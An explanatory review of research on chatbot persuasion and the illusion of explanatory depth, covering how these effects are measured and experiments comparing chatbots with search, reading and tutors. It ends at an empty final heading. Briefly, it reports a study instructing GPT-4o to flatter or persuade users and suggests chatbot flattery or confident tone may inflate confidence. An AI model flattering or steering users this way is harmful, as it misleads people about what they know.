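# AI persuasion and the illusion of understanding: how chatbots change opinions and people's sense of what they know

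## What do persuasion and the illusion of explanatory depth mean, and how are they measured?

Persuasion is a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions caused by a message or conversation. The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. Psychologists studied both for years before the arrival of chatbots, AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that people talk to in ordinary language. Chatbots connect the two subjects because people ask them to explain things and to help them decide what to think, often in the same conversation.

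Suppose a woman hears that her city may stop taxing buildings and tax only the land under them. She mildly opposes the idea and has a vague notion of how it would work, so she asks a chatbot about it. Ten minutes later, her support has risen from 40 to 55 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), and her rating of her own understanding of the policy has risen from 3 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

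Her opinion and her sense of understanding are separate outcomes, so a researcher has to ask about each. The researcher also needs a test to find out whether she could now explain the policy to a neighbour, for instance why economists expect landowners, and not their tenants, to bear such a tax.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, two psychologists at Yale University, gave the illusion its name in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). By "folk science" they meant the rough theories that everyone carries around about how the world works. Scientists often find holes in a theory when they try to write it down, they observed, whereas most people hardly ever have to write an explanation out and so never run into the holes. Their experiments made people run into them. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on memory and the illusion, describes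 the steps:

1. Participants learn to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with sample explanations that show what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like.
2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step has to cause the next.
4. They answer a question that requires a grasp of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
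5. They rate their understanding again on the same scale.

Later researchers often keep just the core of this: rate, explain, rate again.

People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. The first group was only sixteen Yale students, but Rozenblit and Keil got the same result with younger students and with people who had less education. When the researchers warned participants at the outset that they would have to explain the devices, the drop was smaller, but "the illusion held", according to *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a Skeptophilia blog post that reproduces parts of the paper. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) also found the illusion for devices, in three studies with 607 people in all. Other studies have applied the procedure to political policies, including *Political Extremism Is Supported by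 an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach and colleagues, 2013) and *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston, 2023).

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments that are a good guide to the size of the drop in people's self-rated understanding and the difficulty of measuring it. Participants recruited online in the United States and Canada rated their understanding of six items from 1 to 7, explained one item, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

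| Meyers and colleagues: average drop, in points on the 7-point scale | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | Control group, who explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people, six devices) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Experiment 2 (327 people, same devices) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people, devices, natural events and economic issues) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

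The ratings drop by well under a point on a 7-point scale, and people who only copied text also lowered theirs. Meyers and colleagues point out that people tend to rate themselves higher the first time than the second, even if nothing happens in between, and that rating themselves again may prompt some reflection. In the second experiment this accounts for about half of the drop, so a researcher without a control group would have estimated the effect of explaining at roughly twice its actual size. In the third experiment the difference between explaining an item and explaining nothing was only 0.06 points, though that estimate is noisy because each person explained only one item.

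The middle column shows that people who had just tried to explain a piano key or a sewing machine also became less sure about speedometers, and in the third experiment people who had tried to explain a zipper became less sure about how snow forms. At least part of the drop looks like a general loss of confidence, because failing to explain a zipper doesn't expose a gap in what someone knows about snow. The usual account of the illusion is that writing an explanation exposes particular gaps, but a lower rating afterward is not good evidence that a person has found out which specific things they didn't know.

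The groups that had to write an explanation were smaller than the control groups (156 people against 172 in the second experiment, 119 against 145 in the third), which suggests that some people quit when they saw the task. If those people were less reflective, losing them would exaggerate the effect. Meyers and colleagues reply that the third experiment had more of this uneven drop-out but smaller effects. That is somewhat reassuring, though the third experiment also used different items.

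#### Why devices and not capital cities

Rozenblit and Keil used the same method to test other kinds of knowledge. People overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the illusion as much smaller for facts and stories and absent for procedures.

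Rozenblit and Keil attribute the illusion partly to explanations being harder to check than facts or procedures. People asked to name the capital of Brazil can either do it or they can't, and a recipe is finished when the dish is made. An explanation has no such clear end. Saying that a zipper's slider pushes the teeth together feels complete until someone asks why the teeth then stay together. Rozenblit and Keil also thought that people mistake the parts they can see for the whole mechanism, and mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. Everyday language encourages this last mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which button to press, not anything about radio waves. A person who can operate the speaker may well answer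 "yes, I understand it" in good faith.

They also thought the illusion was useful, because nobody can trace every causal chain to its end, and a feeling of having understood enough helps people decide when to stop looking. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives another reason for the illusion, which is that people may count whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

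The confusion over "how does this work?" also supports an objection to the whole procedure. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argue that people misread the first rating question. If people think it is about general familiarity, and realise only when asked to explain that the researcher meant a full causal chain, their second rating is lower because they are answering a harder question, not necessarily because they had overestimated their understanding. Meyers and colleagues tested this. In their first experiment, they asked people how well they understood each device. In the second, they told people, before both ratings, to consider whether they could state "precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". The drop for the item explained hardly changed (0.39 points, then 0.36), which is strong evidence that misreading doesn't fully explain it. However, the starting ratings for the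 same six devices were about half a point lower in the second experiment. The two experiments used different people, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people rate their understanding more generously when the question is vague.

### Four things that can change separately

A drop in ratings shows that people came to think their first rating was too high, but not whether their second was accurate. Judging accuracy requires distinguishing perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand something, from actual understanding, which is how well they can explain or apply it when tested. A test might grade a written explanation against an expert's or set a problem that people cannot solve by reciting what they have read. The philosophical essay *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that understanding and the sense of understanding are often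 disconnected.

The woman in the example moved from 3 to 5 in perceived understanding, possibly because she learned a good deal. She has an illusion of understanding if her rating now exceeds what she can explain. An experimenter studying learning from a chatbot therefore has to measure both her rating and her ability to explain, and ideally compare her with someone who learned about the same tax in another way.

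Two further quantities concern her opinion. One is the opinion itself, or attitude, meaning how far she favours or opposes the tax. The other is her confidence in that opinion. Any of the four can move while the rest stay put:

- *Perceived understanding.* The chatbot offers a smooth explanation with a well-chosen comparison. She rates herself a 5, but when a friend asks why landlords could not simply raise the rent, she has no answer.
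- *Actual understanding.* She learns why the supply of land matters, and in the same conversation discovers how hard it is to value land separately from the house on it. She knows more than before and still rates herself a 3.
- *Opinion.* The chatbot mentions that households like hers would pay less. She moves from 40 to 55 without any better idea of how the tax works.
- *Confidence.* She asks for arguments against the tax and gets six. She stays at 40, but where she was once unsure she is now certain.

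The examples are invented, but *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes* reports a real case of perceived understanding changing on its own. Photos that added no information about a process made people think they understood it better. The proposed reason is that a photo makes related thoughts come to mind more easily, and people mistake that ease for knowledge.

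When questions have right answers, researchers can also check calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten answers is well calibrated if eight are right and overconfident if only five are. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) explains that researchers who study reading often collect confidence ratings before, during or after learning to find out what people believe they know. Calibration applies to the woman's factual beliefs about the tax, but not directly to her view that the city should adopt it, because that view rests partly on her values and there is no answer key to check it against.

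### How researchers measure persuasion

The woman might have moved from 40 to 55 without being persuaded by the chatbot, either because she drifted towards the middle or because she gave a more considered answer the second time, as the people who copied out the bedroom description did. To isolate the effect of the conversation, researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot that argues for the land tax and others to have a control conversation about something unrelated, such as looking after a dog. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody measured. If their answers later differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation about the tax caused the difference.

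The effect an experiment measures depends on what the control group does. If the control group chats about dogs while the other group chats about a tax, the comparison measures the effect of the whole tax conversation, including its facts and arguments. If the control group instead reads an article with the same arguments, the comparison measures what conversation adds to reading. Two research teams can report very different effects for the same chatbot because they used different controls.

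Suppose both groups start at an average of 45 on the 100-point scale. After the conversations, the land-tax group averages 49 and the dog group 46. The effect is the 3-point difference between the groups at the end, not the 4 points that the land-tax group moved.

Three points on one team's scale cannot be set beside half a point on another team's 7-point scale. Researchers therefore often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are:

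effect in SDs = (average in the chatbot group − average in the control group) ÷ SD

If the SD is 30, the effect is 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person at the middle of the control group from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD a small effect, so this one is very small.

The SD depends on who takes part and on how the researcher builds the measure, so effects reported in SDs are less comparable across studies than they look. In the first experiment of Meyers and colleagues, the drop for items people had not explained was about 1.4 times as large in points as the drop for the item they had explained (0.54 against 0.39), but nearly twice as large in SDs (0.37 against 0.20). Much of the difference between these ratios arises because the researchers averaged five ratings per person for the unexplained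 items, and averages vary less from person to person than single ratings do.

Another common unit is the percentage point, which measures a change in a share, such as the share of people who favour the tax. If everyone above 50 counts as in favour, support in the invented example is roughly 45% in the control group and 49% in the land-tax group, a difference of 4 percentage points. That could decide a close referendum, although it is the same very small effect as before. If nearly everyone had started far below 50, a 3-point shift in scores would have moved fewer people above 50. Some researchers also call one point on a 0–100 attitude scale a "percentage point", but a change measured that way doesn't show how many people changed sides.

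These figures are all averages, so an effect of 3 points could mean that everyone moved by 3 points, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest did not move. That difference matters for concerns about manipulation.

#### Survey experiments and field experiments

Most of the evidence on chatbots and opinions comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, randomly assign them a task such as a set conversation, and ask them questions before or after it. This design is good at establishing cause. If two groups given different tasks differ at the end, and neither lost more participants than the other, the conversation caused the difference, at least for those participants on that day.

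An experiment like this cannot show how often such conversations happen outside the study. The participants talked about a land tax because a researcher paid them to, and many would never have raised the subject themselves or would have closed the window after the second reply. Some participants also guess the purpose of the study and give the answer they think the researcher wants. Researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire five minutes later whether the new opinion lasts. They can test that by asking again after some weeks, but they usually still rely on what people say about themselves, and someone who rates their support for the tax at 55 may still vote against it.

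In a field experiment, researchers randomise people who are going about their normal activity. For example, they might give a random half of a city's voters free use of a chatbot for the two months before a referendum on a land tax, then survey both halves. Because people decide for themselves whether to ask about the tax, the result is much closer to the effect of chatbots in ordinary life. However, the average effect is smaller and harder to detect. If only one voter in twenty brings up the tax, and the conversation moves each of those people by 10 points, the group's average shifts by half a point. A researcher would need tens of thousands of participants to distinguish that from chance.

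## Do people who learn from a chatbot think they understand more than they do?

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure for zippers and can openers works for chatbots too. *Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment that used a version of it with 102 university students and four questions. The students fell into three groups:

- The chatbot group asked a custom version of ChatGPT for explanations. The researchers controlled its answers in advance.
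- The reading group received the same texts directly, with no chatbot.
- The control group received nothing to read.

Every student predicted how well they could answer the questions, wrote their explanations, and then rated them. The drop from prediction to rating was largest in the chatbot group. That group also wrote less accurate explanations than the reading group, according to human coders and measures of the texts' length, vocabulary and similarity in meaning.

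The chatbot and reading groups got the same text, so the difference between them comes from asking a chatbot, not from the text's length or clarity. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of different parts of asking a chatbot, such as typing the question and knowing that an AI produced the reply.

A larger drop can have two causes. The students may have made higher predictions because they had asked a chatbot. Or they may have predicted about the same as the readers, but absorbed less of the text, explained it worse and then rated themselves lower. Their poorer explanations suggest that the second happened at least to some extent. The students overestimated what they could explain in both cases, but the chatbot made them more confident only in the first.

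The sample is also small. Three equal groups would have 34 students each, and a comparison between two groups of that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Small experiments that find a difference tend to overestimate it, because results inflated by luck are more likely to pass the statistical test. The result is a reason to expect an effect in this direction, but it is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

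*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (Yong, Estey and Nacenta, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment that also measured both confidence and learning. Twelve students on a second-year algorithms course had three 90-minute sessions, one with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, one with a human tutor and one with an animated visualisation of the algorithm. Their belief in their own ability rose more with the chatbot than with the tutor, but their quiz results were lowest after the chatbot and highest after the tutor. Belief in their ability rose most after the visualisation, which they made little active use of and ranked last. Twelve students are too few to establish the order of the three methods, but the result fits the earlier finding that uninformative photos make people think they understand a process better. Chatbots are probably one of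 many things that can raise people's confidence more than their knowledge.

### Chatbot summaries and web search

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven far larger experiments, with 10,462 participants in all, which they report in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group learned about it from ChatGPT and the other from an ordinary Google search. They could take as long as they liked before writing the advice.

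Melumad and Yun judged the depth of people's knowledge by what they said they had learned and by the advice they wrote. They measured the advice's length, its factual content and how much it differed from everyone else's, and showed it to readers who didn't know which tool the writer had used. Melumad (2025) reports in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that the ChatGPT users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. Readers found it less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

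To check whether ChatGPT had shown people a narrower range of facts, Melumad and Yun had 1,979 people type a single query and then showed all of them the same facts, either as a set of linked web pages or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summaries still led to thinner advice. In another experiment, everyone used Google, and its AI Overview led to thinner advice on healthier living than its standard results did. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes both experiments.

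Adding sources to the summaries didn't help. In an experiment with about 800 people, a version of ChatGPT supplied live web links, but only about one in four people clicked on any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. The ChatGPT users' knowledge was still shallower than that of people who had searched the web.

The ChatGPT users in these experiments also felt that they had learned less, which was consistent with the advice they gave. This doesn't fit well with the idea that chatbots inflate people's sense of understanding.

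People can feel they learned less and still overestimate what they learned, so that result is consistent with the direct test. For example, a chatbot user might rate her learning at 4 when a web searcher says 5, but be able to explain only enough to deserve a 2. Melumad and Yun compared the two groups' ratings with each other, not with a test of what each person could explain. Timing may also matter, because according to Science News Explores, people wrote their advice before the researchers asked how much they had learned. Writing an explanation tends to lower people's ratings, so these ratings may miss any overconfidence people had when they closed the chat.

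The advice is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because people who put less effort into writing will write less even if they know just as much. Hedrih notes that the participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to try harder, although later experiments gave the same result for topics that mattered personally to their participants. A short test with set questions would have helped to show whether people knew less or had put less effort into writing.

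### Overestimating a score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, precisely measured how much people overestimated their test scores, rather than their understanding. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT open beside the questions. Participants had to consult it at least once per problem. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right, how many ChatGPT would have got right alone, and how many they would have got right without it.

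| Correct answers out of 20 | Participants' average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 (100 runs) |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 (3,543 other people, in an earlier study) |

People overestimated their score with ChatGPT by 3.5 questions. They overestimated ChatGPT's own score by even more, which probably explains much of the error. When describing how they had worked, 145 of the 246 participants showed a high level of trust in the chatbot, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does this and expects to get 17 right is mistaken about how good ChatGPT is at logic problems, but she doesn't necessarily think she understands the problems herself. If she had used a better model that got 19 right, her estimate would have been too low, even though she understood just as much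 as before.

Misjudging a score is therefore different from misjudging one's understanding, and Fernandes and colleagues did not ask anyone to explain an answer. Their results do hint at how well people understood. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 82 when people were right and 77 when they were wrong. Anyone who had followed the argument closely should have doubted the wrong answers more. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* mentions the illusion of explanatory depth as a possible reason for the overconfidence, though the experiment didn't test it.

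The people without AI in the table came from an earlier study, so they may have differed from the ChatGPT users in other ways. The published version of the research includes a second experiment. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, half of the participants in that experiment worked without AI, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. The overestimation appeared again, so careless estimating probably doesn't explain it.

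In the earlier study without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. But in Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT users overestimated themselves by similar amounts at all performance levels. This may be partly because using the same chatbot pulled everyone's scores together. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, which leaves little difference between strong and weak performers.

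Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher AI literacy judged their scores less accurately. They measured literacy with a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding of AI, critical appraisal of it and practical use. Only technical understanding was clearly related to overestimation, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Participants rated their own abilities on the questionnaire, and those who rated themselves generously may have done the same when estimating their test scores. The result therefore gives no good reason to think that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

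### What people retain without the chatbot

A good score with a chatbot's help is weak evidence of what a person can do alone. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students performed 48% better in mathematics with ChatGPT but then did 17% worse than a control group in exams.

In a longer study, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, André Barcaui, a professor in Rio de Janeiro, randomly assigned 120 business students to study basic AI concepts with ChatGPT or with course notes, academic databases and ordinary search engines. They had up to two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation. *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Barcaui gave the students a surprise multiple-choice test of their grasp of the concepts 45 days after the initial study phase. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of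 the questions correctly and the other group 68.5%, a difference of about two questions in twenty. The difference was larger for technical topics than for topics such as ethics.

The ChatGPT group had also spent much less time studying, 3.2 hours on average against 5.8. Barcaui still found a difference after adjusting for this, but the students chose how long to study, and those who stopped early may have differed in other ways. The adjustment therefore can't show what would have happened if both groups had studied for three hours. Only 85 of the 120 students came back for the test, though the drop-out was similar in the two groups. Barcaui speaks of an "illusion of competence", but the ChatGPT group's lower scores six weeks later don't show that those students had expected to do better.

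A laboratory experiment in Quebec gave a less clear result. Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, had 60 people write short answers to twelve questions, such as what threatens sea turtles, using either a chatbot or a web search with no AI. About half an hour later, they gave an unannounced memory test. The chatbot group got 43.3% right and the web group 50.6%, but the analysis included only 56 people, too few to tell whether the difference was real or due to chance. The chatbot group reported less effort, and the two groups' written answers were about equally accurate.

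People in the chatbot group were free to check the chatbot's answers on the web. The 17 who did so at least once scored 51.2% on the memory test, about the same as the web group, while the 10 who never did scored 29.8%. Marois and colleagues conclude that how people use a chatbot may matter more than whether they use one. That is plausible, but people chose whether to check, and those who did were probably also more attentive.

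Researchers at the MIT Media Lab studied people's skill at spotting fake news. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, sometimes with a chatbot's help and sometimes alone. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that they were 21% more accurate with the chatbot. By the fourth week, though, their accuracy on new items without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of them felt they were getting better.

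Those people's sense of their own skill had moved in the wrong direction, which is closer to an illusion of understanding than a low memory score is. But a quarter of 67 is only about 17 people, and most participants did not report improving. The 15-point fall compares participants with their own earlier scores, not with a group that judged headlines for a month without a chatbot. Tiredness or harder items in the last week could explain part of it, especially as the researchers had only about 50 news items to draw on. People's later judgement benefited more when the chatbot asked questions than when it gave direct answers.

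### Evidence that people do learn from chatbots

The largest experiments on political knowledge found no disadvantage to using chatbots instead of search engines. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked 1,147 people in the UK how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed without research.

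Researching a topic made people believe true statements more and false ones less, about equally whether they used a chatbot or search. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the effect of research was 0.26 and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02. The chatbot users took slightly less time, about 18 minutes against 20. In a further study with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to flatter or persuade its users made no detectable difference to what they learned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes the results as showing that chatbots left people better informed.

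The phrase "as effectively as" is slightly too strong. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. The 95% interval around their estimate runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which includes larger differences. The best estimate is that people learn equally well with both tools, but either tool could still have a modest advantage.

These results are compatible with the poorer explanations and advice in the other experiments, because they concern a different kind of knowledge. Someone can learn that a claim about immigration is false without being able to explain how immigration policy works. Luettgau and colleagues did not ask people how well they felt they understood the topics. Even if they had, the illusion would have been harder to find, because people overestimate their knowledge of facts much less than their grasp of mechanisms.

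In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), participants tried a chatbot designed to help voters compare political parties. They mostly agreed that they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape", with a median answer of 5 on a 7-point scale. Daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain compared with people who rarely or never used one. The study didn't test what participants learned, so the daily users' higher ratings may reflect greater knowledge, enthusiasm for chatbots or both. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measures political knowledge and confidence in one's understanding separately, but it examines which features of a conversation are associated with changes in each and doesn't compare chatbots with another way of learning.

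Research in education is more favourable to chatbots. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025, each pooling many studies, that all link the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines twelve randomised trials of personalised learning aids built on language models, with 955 students in all. On average, the aids raised knowledge scores by 0.53 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 70th percentile. But results varied so much between trials that the effect in a new trial could plausibly fall between −0.81 and 1.88 SD, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

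Some of the contrast with Barcaui's result may come from how students used the tools. Marois and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly concerned structured learning, guided by a teacher or a course. A learning aid that makes students practise differs from a chatbot that gives them what they need for a presentation. The favourable trials are therefore good evidence that people can learn from language models, but weaker evidence that they do so without such guidance. Test scores alone also cannot show whether students overestimate what they know.

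People perform better while they have a chatbot's help, and they can pick up facts from it about as well as from a search engine. Afterwards, though, they tend to give poorer explanations and advice than people who read or searched for themselves, and there is some evidence that they remember less. Findings on how well people feel they understand are mixed: Melumad and Yun's ChatGPT users felt they had learned less than web searchers did, while Yong and colleagues' students gained more confidence from a chatbot than from a tutor. The claim that chatbots widen the gap between perceived and actual understanding rests mainly on one experiment with 102 students. None of these experiments had some people talk freely to a chatbot about a policy such as the land tax and others search the web, then measured both how well they thought they could explain it and how well they actually could. Whether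 any overconfidence lasts beyond the day of the conversation is also untested.

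## Why does a chatbot's answer feel like understanding?

Suppose the woman asking about the land tax closes the chat sure that she can explain it, but then can't. She may be counting what the chatbot can tell her as something she knows. The answer may have read so smoothly that she didn't notice the steps she hadn't followed. Or perhaps any explanation, even a wrong one, would have made her more confident. All three could be true, but they predict different results. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on web search or on trust in AI, and few of those experiments tested what people understood after a chat.

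### Knowledge within reach

Most people who say that vaccines train the immune system could not explain much more than that. They leave the rest to immunologists, who leave the workings of their laboratory refrigerators to engineers. Cognitive scientists call this a community of knowledge. It works well as long as people know whom to ask, but they can easily lose track of which parts of the shared knowledge they know themselves.

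In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on whether the internet adds to this confusion. In the basic version, some participants looked up explanations online and others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, and the people who had searched rated themselves higher. The researchers concluded that people were treating information they could find online as knowledge they already had.

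They didn't compare the ratings with actual explanations, as Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, so the searchers may have overestimated themselves or the others may have underestimated themselves. Mattes and Pieschl therefore had 166 people write explanations of things like why Swiss cheese has holes, with the internet for one question and without it for another. People rated their confidence in giving a good answer from 1 to 7, and independent raters scored the answers from 0 to 7. Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points when they could use the internet and by 0.25 when they could not. The difference was about the same after writing.

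That effect is small, at 0.19 SD before writing, compared with 0.55 SD in an earlier experiment by Pieschl. It is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. People also made the first rating before they searched, so they can't have confused what they found with what they knew. They may have expected too much of the internet. Overestimation fell when Mattes and Pieschl showed people the scoring scheme in advance, which suggests that some of it comes from vague ideas of what a good explanation contains.

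In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2021) measured learning directly in five experiments. People studied for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information without a search. The searchers learned less but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. This complicates the comparison between ChatGPT and Google in Melumad and Yun's experiments, where the ChatGPT users felt they had learned less. If web search inflates confidence too, that feeling doesn't show that the ChatGPT users judged their own knowledge accurately.

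*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of doctors' self-assessment, lists six studies in which using the internet or another outside source made people think they themselves knew more, and one that failed to replicate the finding. The review adds that this mistake may do little harm to doctors who will use the same reference works when treating patients.

A related finding has held up less well. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that hard general-knowledge questions bring computers and search engines to mind, which would fit the idea that people treat the internet as an extension of memory. A replication in 2018 failed, and Sparrow objected that it had shown participants the same words repeatedly. A further attempt, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, did not confirm the effect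 either. The failed replications weaken the wider theory about memory, but they don't bear directly on the confidence ratings.

The cause of the search effect is also in dispute. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations. In the last experiment, some participants didn't search but saw a list of search results with short previews before reading, and they were as confident as the searchers. Eliseev and Marsh argue that the previews made the explanations feel familiar. The experiment shows that the effect doesn't require people to search for themselves, but it doesn't rule out the original account, because a list of results could also remind people how much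 they can look up.

The closest evidence on chatbots is the experiment with 102 students, in which the chatbot group and the reading group got identical texts, but only the chatbot group had asked for them. A better test would copy the 2015 design. If people mistake access to information for knowledge, asking a chatbot about land taxes should also make them more confident about tornadoes. If their confidence rises only for land taxes, the cause is more likely to be something about the answer itself.

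### Answers that read easily

A student who struggles through a badly written chapter at least finds out where she got stuck. A chatbot's answer is usually complete, well ordered and in plain language, so she can read to the end without stopping. Psychologists call this ease of processing "fluency", and people often take it as a sign that they have understood. Uninformative photos probably make people feel they understand more in the same way.

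In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi found that people became more confident in their own knowledge when answers were easier to retrieve. Search engines now make retrieval easier by showing many answers in boxes above the links. A chatbot takes over more of the work, because it also chooses between sources and combines them. The previews in Eliseev and Marsh's last experiment also fit this link between ease and confidence, although the pictures on the web pages they tested did not affect confidence.

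The other half of the argument is that reading a chatbot's answer takes less effort. Someone who has to compare three web pages on land taxes will probably notice that they disagree about rents, and will have to work out why. A summary can remove both the disagreement and the work. ChatGPT users made less effort in both Melumad and Yun's experiments and Barcaui's. But Melumad and Yun's participants noticed that they had learned less, whereas the fluency account predicts the opposite. People seem able to tell, at least sometimes, that an answer came too easily.

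Fluency also can't explain the result with the 102 students, because the reading group had the same texts. To test fluency directly, researchers would still need to give two groups chatbot answers with the same content, one harder to read than the other. If both groups felt equally sure that they understood, and explained the topic equally well, fluency would not be the reason.

### Does explanation raise confidence by itself?

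In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of which pieces of information had most influenced an AI system's decision. People find such charts hard to read. The participants rated them in seven scenarios, with and without a paragraph of explanation written by a language model. The paragraph raised their perceived understanding of how the system made decisions by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale, and their trust in the system by 0.26 points. The effect appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts before.

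The comparison supports a causal claim because the same people saw the charts both ways. However, Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone could read a chart correctly afterward. The charts are confusing and the paragraphs may have been good, so people may have been right to feel that they understood more.

*Learning Through Dialogue* does measure both confidence and knowledge in conversations much more like the one about the land tax. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment in the United States or India with a chatbot. Before and after each conversation, people answered questions about the issue and rated their confidence in their understanding of it. The researchers compared these changes with the share of the chatbot's replies that consisted of explanation.

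The more explanation a conversation contained, the more the user's confidence rose. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this association ran through the user's own reflection, which they measured by counting words such as "realize" and "understand" in the user's messages. Reflection accounted for part of the association, but more explanation also went with a larger rise in confidence among users whose messages showed similar amounts of reflection.

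The paper describes explanation as helping people learn by engaging them, but in the association it reports through engagement, more explanation went with smaller gains in knowledge. The overall association between explanation and knowledge gains was also slightly negative, though too weak to distinguish from chance. One possible reason is that the chatbot had instructions both to explain and to ask open-ended questions, so a conversation with more explanation may have left the user less to work out. Longer conversations went with larger gains in knowledge mainly among people who wrote more reflectively and people who felt capable of understanding politics.

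All of these findings are correlational. Nobody randomly assigned people more or less explanation, and users helped determine how much they got. Someone who is already becoming more confident may ask questions that invite long explanations. If an experiment varied the amount of explanation at random and confidence stayed the same, the confidence result would be much less interesting.

Steyvers and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly that kind, but it measured trust in the AI's answers, not perceived understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that they showed 301 people explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement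 moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there after the system was gone. A chatbot's confident tone may therefore cause some of what looks like the effect of explanation, and so may its flattery. However, von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations improved people's judgement of their own abilities when the explanations made clear where the model's reasoning differed from the person's.

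### When the answer is wrong

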